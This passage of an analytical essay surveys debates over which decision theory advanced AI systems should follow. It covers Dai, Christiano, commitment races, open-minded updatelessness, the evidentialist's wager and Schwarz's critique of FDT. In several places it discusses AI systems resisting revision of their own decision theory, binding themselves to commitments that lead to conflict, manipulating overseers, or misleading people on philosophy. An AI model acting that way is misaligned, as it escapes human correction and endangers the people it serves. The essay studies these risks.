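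Dai infers that work on legible problems may do little good or even harm. Suppose researchers will solve all the legible problems in 10 years and a hidden flaw in the system's decision theory in 15. Leaders release the system in year 10, and it runs with the flaw for five years. If extra staff solve the legible problems two years early, it runs with the flaw for seven. But if someone gets the leaders to understand the flaw before the release, they wait until year 15 and the system never runs with it, even though researchers solve it no sooner. Dai therefore considers making a problem highly legible "almost as good as solving it".

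One critic called the weak point of this reasoning the "halt assumption", the idea that leaders will stop if they can see a problem. The critic pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. If leaders would release the system in year 8 whatever anyone told them, explaining the flaw to them would gain no time. This is an objection to Dai's remedy, but the flaw itself would do more damage if leaders didn't wait, because the system would run with it for longer.

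The same critic suspected that people neglect many obscure problems for good reason. Dai's argument does not rebut this, because a problem's obscurity is not evidence of its importance. Showing that an error in decision theory is important requires a separate argument about the harm it would cause.

Dai is not hopeful about his remedy. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he lists the problems he has tried to explain. One is AI philosophical competence, which he says people will need in order to avoid "catastrophic post-AGI philosophical errors" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches humans across most kinds of thinking). He doubts that anyone can make every problem on the list clear to the people who matter. He sees some hope in explaining them to future AI advisers, but those advisers would have to be good at philosophy to understand the problems.

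Dai has also come to think that solving metaphilosophy will take several decades or more, judging by fields such as the philosophy of mathematics (*Wei Dai's Shortform*). This is one of his reasons for wanting a long pause in AI development. By July 2026 he no longer thought that a pause spent on reflection would be enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) writes that humans themselves "aren't safe" and cannot safely build or oversee powerful AI. This makes his position harder to act on, because if human judgement is that unreliable, people can't simply use the extra decades to work out the right theory and install it.

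### Two aligned systems and a credence of 0.213

Some readers doubt that there is a right way to do philosophy. One, who was building a company, told Dai that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong without regular contact with reality, and that people may just be making up their philosophical methods. Another reader replied that this would make it riskier to delegate philosophy to AI. If no method is correct, a more intelligent system might not arrive at the one its makers would have wanted.

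An essay on "wisdom concepts" develops this reply in detail. A concept belongs in this group if our view of it affects what we count as a catastrophic mistake and nobody can clearly verify which view is correct. Decision theory meets both conditions. An agent who leaves the visible $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem has made a mistake according to CDT but has chosen well according to an updateless theory, and counting her money doesn't settle which theory is right. The essay's list also includes anthropic reasoning and the question of what makes a belief rational.

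The essay opens with an admitted caricature, a dialogue between two copies of an AI called AlignedBot. AlignedBot has mastered every subject that offers objective feedback, and humanity is safe from extinction. The copies discuss whether to trade with superintelligences in other universes. One copy assigns a probability of 0.213 to a certain distant superintelligence making decisions the way it does. When asked why it trusts the principles behind that figure, it answers that they have worked, citing good Brier scores in many settings.

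A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 0.213 for rain scores about 0.62 on a wet day and 0.05 on a dry one. But the copy's figure of 0.213 concerns another universe, where nobody can observe the outcome, so it can never be scored. The copy therefore needs a further principle to justify relying on its methods where nobody can check them, and its partner asks what justifies that principle. They consider passing the question to more copies of themselves, but realise that the humans have already done this and that they are those copies. They then propose to "idealize" the views in their developers' old writings, until one of them asks what "idealize" means.

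People who hand the whole question to AI may therefore get answers that repeat the errors they built into it. The first systems given the question will already have some approach to evidence and choice, and they will use it to judge every proposed improvement, including improvements to the approach itself. Their conclusions will then shape later systems. Developers can't infer that the initial approach is sound just because the AI is skilled and hasn't seized power, since a system with a different approach could have the same record.

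In another example from the essay, an updateless AI tries to protect itself against its own early ignorance by committing to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. But it defines "maximally wise" using its present methods, which include assigning a prior probability to every hypothesis. It later concludes that this is the wrong way to think about uncertainty, but the commitment it made in order to be open-minded now binds it permanently to the old method.

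Handing the question to a large population of simulated human minds might not avoid the problem. According to the essay, someone would have to choose whose minds to copy, and competition might spread philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

The argument's strongest claim is that a system's good performance in checkable subjects does not guarantee that its views are right in subjects where they can't be checked. The argument is weaker on how far those views would differ from what people would accept after careful thought, which the author calls an open question. Having humans work on an uncheckable subject first does not make it checkable, so early human work could also build in an error. The author leaves others to decide how much of this work to do and what kind.

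### The case for working on AI decision theory now

Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen make a narrower case in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors pay for individual projects. They want to change how AI systems reason about decision theory, especially by reducing leanings towards causal decision theory (CDT) that training produces by accident. They claim that if AI is aligned with human values, humanity could lose all its resources through badly handled acausal dealings, or multiply the value it creates through well-handled ones. One danger they name is an acausal money pump, in which agents that the AI never contacts drain its resources. If AI is not aligned, they still want it to cooperate with distant agents, because some distant civilisations may partly share human values. Both the total loss and the multiplied value are upper limits, and the proposal doesn't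 estimate how likely either is.

Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen argue that people can't leave the work to a later generation with better AI, because an early leaning may persist. An agent that favours causal decision theory (CDT) will want its successors to favour it too, and they say the same is true of other theories. Early models could also influence people, most of whom know little about decision theory, have no firm views on it, and can talk to a language model far more easily than to a human expert. If these models lean towards CDT, their users may come to lean that way too, which could start a self-reinforcing cycle. They add that this could happen even if nobody involved ever used the words "decision theory".

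The proposal explains how errors could persist, but not how strongly. Models might persuade users who have no settled view, and those users might change their minds again when they hear a better argument. The error becomes permanent only if someone makes an irreversible choice before they do. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen think this could happen, because they expect models to improve more slowly at decision theory than at persuasion and prediction, and they think acausal dealings might begin early. They discuss the timing in more depth in a document that they share only on request, so the public case for urgency rests mostly on plausibility.

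Thomas Larsen, who helped to fund the project, called it "very promising" and still had two doubts. The subject is so difficult that he considered zero progress "somewhat likely", and he was unsure whether progress would do good or harm. These doubts affect the value of the work differently. Let p be the chance of making progress, q the chance that progress helps, G the gain if it helps and H the loss if it harms:

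Value of the work = p × (q × G − (1 − q) × H)

A low p shrinks the result but can't turn it negative, so if G is enormous the work may still be worth doing. Doubt about q is more serious. If G and H are equal and q is 0.6, the value is 0.2 × p × G. If q is 0.5, the value is zero however high the stakes, and below 0.5, the value is negative and falls further as the stakes rise. Appealing to the size of the future therefore answers Larsen's doubt about progress but not his doubt about harm.

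Larsen doesn't say what harm he has in mind, but the proposal contains two possibilities. AI companies might deliberately train their systems towards CDT to make them easier to control, and a campaign against CDT could get in the way. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen believe the two aims are compatible, for instance if companies train only certain systems to follow CDT, but they say this requires care, which they don't expect by default. Alternatively, an AI might learn or reveal something about acausal dealings that leaves it worse off. The wisdom-concepts essay raises the same concern and suggests that people may do better not to learn the details of acausal trade, since what an agent knows about its partners can affect the deal it gets.

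Larsen funded the project anyway. Several people he trusted had only praise for the team when he asked, he thought some people should be working on the subject, and he expected this group to weigh the risks carefully. About six months later he gave it the rest of the money he had to distribute. By then the team had turned to the broader aim of measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions that have no accessible correct answer. It was building a model to criticise arguments. A better critic could help people examine CDT and its rivals without first deciding which theory is right, so the doubt about harm applies less to this project, though the team still has to judge what counts as a good criticism.

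## The view that the questions can wait

In two online exchanges with Dai in the second half of the 2010s, Paul Christiano agreed that philosophical errors could one day be catastrophic, but he expected people to have a very long time to correct them first. He thought developers could make powerful AI safe without settling questions like these, and that a far more capable civilisation could then take its time working on the answers.

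### Centuries of thinking before a critical choice

Some researchers had argued that developers must solve many philosophical problems before building AI, because an autonomous system would lock in whatever answers it started with. Christiano preferred "act-based" agents, which take the actions their users would approve of and have no long-term goals of their own. Such an agent doesn't need a built-in answer to Newcomb's problem. People need the answer only when a real choice depends on it and a mistake would be very serious, such as when they must weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

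Christiano's best guess was that humanity could do many centuries' worth of thinking, at its present rate, before it faced such a choice. He was measuring subjective time, which counts the thinking done by people and machines rather than calendar years. He saw no serious candidate for an early critical choice. He expected expansion into space to be far away in subjective time, though perhaps not in calendar time, and mistakes about simulations or drifting values seemed small to him. He guessed that these issues together might make a 5% difference over the next few hundred subjective years, but called the estimate "pretty unstable".

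If the 5% is a share of everything humanity might achieve, it is a large loss, but Christiano argued that other problems are worse. If humanity had a one in five chance of losing everything because it failed to control AI, removing a tenth of that risk would be worth four times as much as removing a tenth of a 5% loss.

Dai asked how Christiano could know that the harm was small, and pointed out that countries had built large nuclear arsenals, perhaps partly because of a mistaken view of how much to care about distant strangers and future people. Christiano replied that better philosophy would lower the nuclear risk only very slightly, and that greater peace and stability would do orders of magnitude more. He presumes that an error does not do astronomical harm until someone gives an argument that it does. He granted that philosophical errors are a more plausible exception than bad public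 policy or weak computer security. He also expected new technology to make these errors catastrophic eventually, since 200 subjective years might bring five to ten doublings of the economy.

Dai's main objection was that act-based agents might lose out to fully autonomous ones because they depend on humans, who are slow. Christiano thought oversight might add less than 1% to an agent's costs. If act-based agents do lose out, systems whose designers did not leave the questions open will make the major choices.

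Christiano has since developed the plan in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), in which AI systems compete for money and influence on people's behalf while people think about what they want. In the discussion of that piece, he told a critic that he still saw little empirical support for the fear that societies would widely and permanently slide backwards. He has also considered one question in decision theory, whether people should cooperate with distant civilisations that reason as they do. He guessed that learning what this idea recommends, how seriously to take it and whether anyone can act on it would be worth 5–10% as much as learning how to align AI. He later said that two of the figures behind this guess were too low.

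### Leaving the foundations to early AI or to idealised humans

Rohin Shah reached a similar view from his work in machine learning. He expects the first powerful AI systems to be only somewhat more capable than humans, and thinks developers can make them safe by working directly on machine-learning methods. In his view, those systems can then help solve the foundations of decision theory before anyone builds much stronger ones, which may need that theory to be safe. He noted that updateless decision theory does little to explain a system like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Another researcher answered that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory strongly influenced how people built such systems.

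In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah gave reasons to expect AI to be good at philosophy. Humans are only just capable of it, so there may be more room for improvement than in technology, and AI can learn from a great deal of philosophical writing. Dai replied that philosophers, unlike engineers, can't check their ideas against experiments, so an AI might appear to be helping with philosophy while leading people astray, and they would have no way to tell. He also thought it risky to count on AI acquiring philosophical ability in whatever way humans did. Shah called this a strong argument. He remained optimistic but said he had no good arguments for his optimism, and he removed the claim from the newsletter he was writing.

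A participant in one of Christiano's exchanges suggested defining an AI's goals as whatever simulated humans would conclude after long thought. The AI could then start work before anyone had reached those conclusions, as long as its goals could incorporate them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that people hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change through their own reflection, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested.

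All these plans work only if nobody makes an irreversible choice before the thinking is finished, AI systems stay willing to change their approach, and the reflection does not start from the error it is meant to correct.

### Commitment races

An agent may have a reason to make an irreversible choice early even if it knows it has not thought enough. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out her steering wheel, because the other driver must then swerve or crash, but if both do this at once, they both die.

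Kokotajlo argues that an agent that looks only at the expected consequences of its acts will make threats when it expects the victim to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself. It therefore gains by committing itself before its rivals do. The agents would do better as a group if they all waited and learned more, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies, and only later discover that they define bullying differently. Suppose systems A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide, and B can use at most 60. B measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains and gives each system 50. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each system the same fraction of the most it could have got. A could have used 100 and B 60, so A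 is due 62.5 and B 37.5. Each has committed to fight if it gets less than its fair share. Their demands add up to 112.5, so they go to war, which they would have avoided if both had used the same rule.

An agent is too late in this race if it learns of another's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made first. It can learn of a commitment by predicting the other agent as well as by meeting it. The more an agent thinks about its rivals, the more of their commitments it discovers, so it has a reason to commit before thinking any further. This weakens the protection that Christiano's centuries of thinking would give.

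Humans could also have little time to correct AI systems. If the systems did as much thinking in one year as humanity now does in 100, they would do about 300 years' worth of thinking at today's rate in three calendar years. Nearly all the thinking done in those years would be theirs, and humans would have only three years to correct it.

Humans rarely ruin one another with rash vows, but Kokotajlo points out that an AI could make a vow binding by rewriting its own code. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that an AI could also do this by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. Binding commitments could also help AI systems cooperate, since each could promise to cooperate if and only if the other makes the same promise. AI systems could face choices about such commitments without encountering distant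 civilisations or expanding into space, so these choices could arise much earlier than the ones Christiano considered, though he did list bargaining among the subjects where ignorance might be harmful. Kokotajlo does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and is not certain that the problem is big.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) gives a reason to doubt that agents must hurry, which is that an agent can refuse to simulate its rivals until it has carefully chosen its own commitment. If all agents do this, their demands may still add up to more than the whole, but they can limit the damage. In the post's example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with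 47%. If both demand d per cent, with d at 50 or more, each is left with 200 − 3d. Demands of 60% leave each with 20%, and demands of two-thirds leave nothing, so the rule works well only if the agents' ideas of fairness are already close.

Within days the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception for any rival that bound itself without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception cannot encourage a rival that doesn't know about it. But if many agents add it, rivals that bind themselves blindly will win after all, and the race may return.

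### Reasons to keep reflecting

An agent may also be unwilling to revise its decision theory. William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and three colleagues describe a choice between two boxes of medicine. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a highly reliable predictor expected you to take only Box B, and none otherwise. Before choosing, you can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that explains the correct decision theory so clearly that everyone who reads it is convinced.

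A follower of CDT who is certain of her theory expects to take both boxes whether or not she buys the book, so she keeps her $5. An equally certain follower of EDT also keeps her $5, and takes one box. Only an agent with some doubt has a reason to buy the book. For the same reason, an AI that is certain of its theory would see nothing to gain from a long period of reflection and might regard it as a waste of resources. It would also want its successors to share its theory, as Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen warn in their funding proposal.

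Human overseers could insist on reflection, but AI might also change their values, by accident or because someone uses it to manipulate them. Shah thought that careful overseers would ask a corrigible AI to guard against accidents. It could hold back any question that might corrupt them until they had a theory of what corruption is. Dai doubted that caution was enough, since competing companies must give customers what they want, and customers may be less careful than overseers. Shah agreed that good overseers and corrigible AI might not be enough to stop deliberate manipulation. More recently, Dai has complained that the alignment teams at AI companies have almost no professional philosophical oversight, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

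The wisdom-concepts essay warns that even an agent willing to reflect may start with the wrong methods and judge every improvement by them. Starting from simulated humans might not avoid this. Christiano's reply about backsliding is somewhat reassuring, but societies usually abandon a bad idea after it has visibly failed. A hidden error in decision theory may never cause a visible failure, so humanity's record of recovering from bad ideas is weaker evidence here.

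### Commitments that an agent can revise

AI systems that commit themselves early could at least make commitments that allow for later discoveries. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies an updateless agent that has overlooked some possibility. When the possibility later occurs to it, a closed-minded agent keeps its original policy, while an open-minded one works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start and adopts the policy that would have looked best given that probability.

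Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if the predictor drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will drive on whatever he does, so she plans to always drive on. A crazy predictor drives on whatever her policy is. If p is the probability that he is crazy, always driving on is worth −10p to Alice. Swerving whenever the predictor drives on is worth −1, so she should choose that policy if p is above 1/10.

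Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She sees the predictor drive on, the idea occurs to her, and she decides she should have given it a probability of 1/2. Driving on now looks worth −5. If she is open-minded, she swerves and gets −1. If she is closed-minded, she drives on and may crash. But a normal predictor can foresee that an open-minded Alice will change her mind, so he drives on to put the idea into her head. She then ends up 1 worse off than if she had been closed-minded, because he would have swerved.

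Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the policy it considers best after improving its view and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to accept some exploitation. But Alice's result depends heavily on the probability of 1/2, and they leave open how an agent should choose such figures. They also note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, since rivals may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment. An agent in a commitment race would therefore face pressure to give up the safeguard.

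Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, explains why a purely updateless agent needs something like this (UDT is updateless decision theory). If it starts with a wide enough range of hypotheses, some of them will describe worlds ruled by lizards who reward it for obeying an arbitrary rule in worlds like ours. Let q be the starting probability of such a world, R the reward there and c the cost of obeying here. The agent obeys if

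q × R > (1 − q) × c

An ordinary agent that sees no lizards lowers q and stops obeying. A purely updateless agent also sees none, but it obeys forever because it still chooses using the original q.

Demski wants an AI to stay updateless about most things but still learn which starting probabilities humans would endorse. Martín Soto objected that no general rule can separate safe learning from unsafe learning, because a rival might punish the agent for learning exactly that. Demski answered that an agent facing the same problem many times can learn on some occasions and refuse on others, gaining part of the benefit of each. Soto replied that the agent must still choose one or the other each time. Demski's answer relies on repetition, so it helps least with irreversible, high-stakes choices, which may come only once.

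Dai doubted that the difficulty had much to do with learning. He thinks working out what an agent's starting probabilities should be is part of philosophy. If so, an AI would have to do some of the postponed philosophy before it could safely postpone the rest. The literature on the method is also small. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists only three posts.

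### Hedging between theories

An AI that has to act before anyone knows the right theory could give some weight to each. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019), in *The evidentialist's wager*, argue that an altruist who does this should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT much more likely to be right. They use the boxes of medicine, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If each dose saves one life and p is the probability that box B is full, the two theories value her options as follows:

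| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 | 8.8 lives in favour of one box |
| **CDT** | 10p | 10p + 1 | 1 life in favour of both |

One way to hedge is to multiply each theory's expected value by the probability that the theory is right and add the results. If e is her credence in EDT, she should take one box when

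8.8 × e > 1 × (1 − e)

which holds when e is above about 10%. If her credence in EDT is only 1%, the left side is 0.088 and the right side is 0.99, so she takes both boxes. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times higher to change her mind.

Now suppose that other people face the same choice, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. Each of them adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the value of taking one box under EDT, but nothing under CDT, because her choice does not affect theirs. With 1,025 such people, the EDT stakes reach 99 lives, and she should take one box even if her credence in EDT is only 1%. MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is a modest number, since by one estimate Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

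Critics can object to putting CDT and EDT on one scale. People who are unsure which moral theory is right often have no way to compare how much an act matters under each. MacAskill and colleagues reply that CDT and EDT differ only in which probabilities they use. Both use the agent's own values for outcomes, so a life counts the same under both.

A critic may still feel that this choice of scale biases the result. In a parallel case, average utilitarians want to raise average welfare and total utilitarians want to raise the total. Suppose we set the scale so that an extra unit of welfare counts equally under both theories in a world of one person. In a world of n people, giving everyone one more unit then counts n times as much under the total theory as under the average theory. This scale therefore settles almost every conflict between the two theories in favor of the total theory.

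MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case where the stakes are higher under CDT. You can win $10,000 or $20,000 for a good charity in a Newcomb problem, and your evil twin faces the same problem for half the money, which he gives to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000. Under EDT, taking one box would be better by $9,600 if you were alone, but your twin's matching choice halves the advantage to $4,800. The common scale therefore doesn't favour EDT by definition. But MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, so in practice it still favours EDT in almost every case.

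Refusing to compare moral theories also has a drawback. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* considers several ways of handling moral uncertainty without such comparisons, including following the theory the agent finds most likely. Each can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

The wager also depends on what you believe about the other agents' values. Some may reason as you do but want the opposite, so their matching choices would do harm by your standards. MacAskill and colleagues say that an exact balance between helpful and harmful agents would be a striking coincidence. Soto pointed out that even if the groups are unequal, the expected effects cancel when you have no idea which is larger. With a million such agents and a 1% credence in EDT, the wager favours one box if you expect at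 least 50.05% of them to share your values and the rest to oppose them. If you instead expect 50.05% to be harmful, their choices make taking both boxes better under EDT as well. Oesterheld, one of the paper's co-authors, told Soto that he expects more helpful agents than harmful ones, partly because values and ways of reasoning are probably correlated.

When enough people's choices are correlated with yours, even a very unlikely theory can also determine what you should do. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million credence in EDT is enough if about 11.4 million people's choices are correlated with yours to the same slight degree. Some researchers who favour cooperation with distant agents are uncomfortable with betting on a view they find absurd just because its stakes are so large, but they think EDT is likely enough not to need such a bet.

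Finally, an agent needs a rule for combining the theories and may also be unsure which rule to use. A rule for handling that doubt would raise the same problem, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. An AI that hedged while waiting for better philosophy would need to choose a rule in the meantime.

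## The view that there is no agreed standard of error

Dai and Christiano disagree about when people must find the right theory of choice, but both assume that an AI could get it wrong. If nobody has established which theory is right, calling an AI's decision theory mistaken may only express a preference for another. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and that such claims "risk being little more than subjective opinions".

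### How philosophers answer Newcomb's problem

Two surveys of professional philosophers, in 2009 and 2020, included Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that of the 1,071 philosophers who answered in 2020, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both, and most of the rest took neither side. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

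Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 21% preferred one box and 73% preferred two. This is evidence for two-boxing if studying the subject changed their minds, but the survey can't rule out that two-boxers are more likely to become decision theorists.

The 2020 survey covered a wider population than the 2009 survey, so PhilPapers warns against comparing their headline figures. A fairer comparison, which uses similar departments and counts everyone who skipped the question, shows that views hardly changed despite eleven years of further argument. Support for one box went from 21.3% to 20.1%, and support for two boxes from 31.4% to 31.2%.

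Opinion on Sleeping Beauty is divided too. Among philosophers who chose a side in 2020, 69% of epistemologists and 54% of others answered one-third.

### The argument from riches

One-boxers usually defend their choice by pointing to their winnings. MacDermott and colleagues give the traditional taunt: "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

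| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two-boxers** | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. A follower of CDT instead compares people within each column, because nobody's choice moved them from one column to the other, and finds the two-boxers always $1,000 ahead. On this view the one-boxers are rich because the predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that being irrational is sometimes better for you.

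Both sides accept every number in the table. They disagree about which people a chooser should compare herself with.

### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, the editors rejected the paper, and he published his objections.

In one of them, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and hardly ever threatens anyone who won't. Schwarz thinks you would be insane to refuse. Under FDT you should refuse, because people whose procedure returns "refuse" rarely receive a threat.

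If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, FDT favours refusing only when the blackmailer threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. Suppose the blackmailer threatens one refuser in ten million and nearly everyone who would pay. A policy of refusing then costs 10 cents on average, compared with about $1 for a policy of paying. But among people who have received a threat, refusers end up $999,999 worse off than payers.

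A commenter on Schwarz's blog defended FDT, arguing that if the blackmailer never errs, a follower of FDT never receives a threat, so the case where she does badly is impossible. If the blackmailer occasionally errs, the commenter argued, such cases are rarer than the ones where FDT protects her. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population than selfish followers of CDT, but he preferred to compare how the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

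Another defender argued on LessWrong that the person facing the blackmailer might be a hypothetical version of you, whose response decides whether the real you receives a threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument is stronger if the blackmailer predicts you by running a conscious simulation, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, because you might then be the simulation.

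Schwarz also describes a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT in his position has none and lives a much better life. The commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way, and that FDT at least makes a man's existence more likely. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better here.

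He proposes to get the benefits of cooperation by changing what an agent wants while keeping CDT. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player values the other's payoff as much as her own. Counting both payoffs, if the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. Cooperating is better either way, so a follower of CDT with these values cooperates. She would also cooperate with a selfish stranger who was certain to defect, even though she would personally lose 1, whereas a follower of FDT would defect.

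Schwarz's caring agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. Schwarz thinks this hardly matters, because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That may be true for humans but not for AI systems, which others can copy or inspect.

Schwarz's technical objection concerns the step in FDT where the agent supposes that a fixed function returns a different output. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars and, in his example, that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this problem open, and until someone solves it, FDT's recommendation is often unclear.

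### Different accounts of what would have happened

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT does best to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma. Schwarz replies that each side understands "depends" differently. A follower of EDT thinks an outcome depends on her act if the act is evidence for it. A follower of CDT denies that Newcomb's problem is fair, because her winnings also depend on the contents of a box that she can't control. Schwarz knows of no independent test of fairness by which FDT always does best in fair problems.

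MacDermott and colleagues show where the theories differ by drawing Newcomb's problem as a causal diagram, in which the agent's decision rule influences both her act and the prediction. CDT changes only the act, which cuts the act's link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. EDT treats the act as evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. FDT changes the rule itself, which also changes the prediction.

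Experiments would not settle the disagreement, because each theory needs a different experiment, and even a flawless one would persuade only people who already thought it was the right one. To estimate the figures CDT needs, researchers would assign people at random to take one box or two, in a way the predictor could not foresee. The two-boxers would leave with $1,000 more on average than the one-boxers. For EDT, researchers would only need to watch people choose for themselves, and the one-boxers would leave with $979,000 more on average. For FDT, researchers would have to change people's decision rules before the predictor studied them, and in the twin case they would have to change both twins' rules together.

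### Scoring a theory by imposing it on everyone

Sjölander proposes a common measure in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. A theory's score is the average utility that would result if a policymaker could make a whole population follow it, perhaps through education. To calculate the score, Sjölander writes an equation for each variable in the problem, replaces everyone's decision theory with the chosen one, and recomputes everything that depends on it.

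In Newcomb's problem, let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "two boxes" prediction would rise if the policymaker imposed CDT instead of EDT. With the usual sums of money,

Score of EDT − score of CDT = $1,000,000 × Δ − $1,000

If the predictor uses only facts such as age and sex, which a person's decision theory doesn't affect, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If the predictor reads eye movements or brain activity that depend on the theory, Δ could be as high as 1, and EDT would win by $999,000. The two theories do equally well when Δ is one in a thousand. The standard story doesn't specify Δ. A predictor can have an excellent record with people as they are and still fail to notice that someone has changed their theory.

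This result assumes that people's beliefs about the population are correct, that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box, and that theories recommending the same act lead to the same prediction. Sjölander also assumes that people act independently, so the analysis doesn't yet cover interactions between copies.

Sjölander adds a theory, personal decision theory, in which an agent maximises her own expected utility under each act instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%. Under Sjölander's version of CDT everyone smokes and 60% do well, while under personal decision theory everyone does well. Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher if agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects people only through their acts. But having correct beliefs here means knowing exactly how each act would turn out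 for oneself, so the result is unsurprising. The proof does not cover Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to the theory itself.

A follower of CDT could accept the measure and still take both boxes. She may agree that schools should teach EDT, but when she faces the boxes she is no longer choosing what anyone learns. An AI developer is more like the policymaker. If a predictor will examine the system after she builds it, her design causes the prediction, so even a developer who follows CDT has reason to build a one-boxer. Schwarz points out that the best design also depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for using FDT. The developer therefore has to guess who will interact with her system.

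### Asking how the predictor works

Neal thinks the debate has failed because people have not described the predictor concretely. He begins with a predictor that could exist today, which sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and uses data on how each category usually chooses. Such a predictor might be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but Neal argues you should take both. Only a predictor that simulates your thoughts gives you a causal reason to take only one box. If it runs several unreliable simulations, you may do best to choose at random. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every case.

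Neal's argument depends on several assumptions. One is that nothing a participant knows about herself changes how accurate she expects the predictor to be in her case. Neal gives the example of a philosophy student who used to be a military intelligence officer. The predictor may be right about 99% of philosophy students, but she may think herself too unusual for that figure to apply to her. For the simulation case, he also assumes that near-perfect prediction is possible only by simulating thoughts, and that an accurate enough simulation would be conscious. Someone who thinks that no computer program could be conscious will conclude that she isn't the simulation, so under CDT she should still take both boxes.

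For the realistic predictor, he relies on common sense. He hopes a detailed description of the set-up will make it clear to everyone that taking both boxes is correct. He also quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend one-boxing because it has the better average return. One-boxing still has the better average return when the predictor is realistic.

Sjölander's measure and Neal's analysis agree in the two extreme cases, favouring two boxes when the predictor relies on fixed traits and one box when it reproduces the participant's reasoning. They conflict when the predictor detects the participant's decision theory from a brain scan without simulating her. If Δ is above one in a thousand, Sjölander's measure favours a theory that recommends one box, while Neal would take two.

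### Puzzles as signs of a gap

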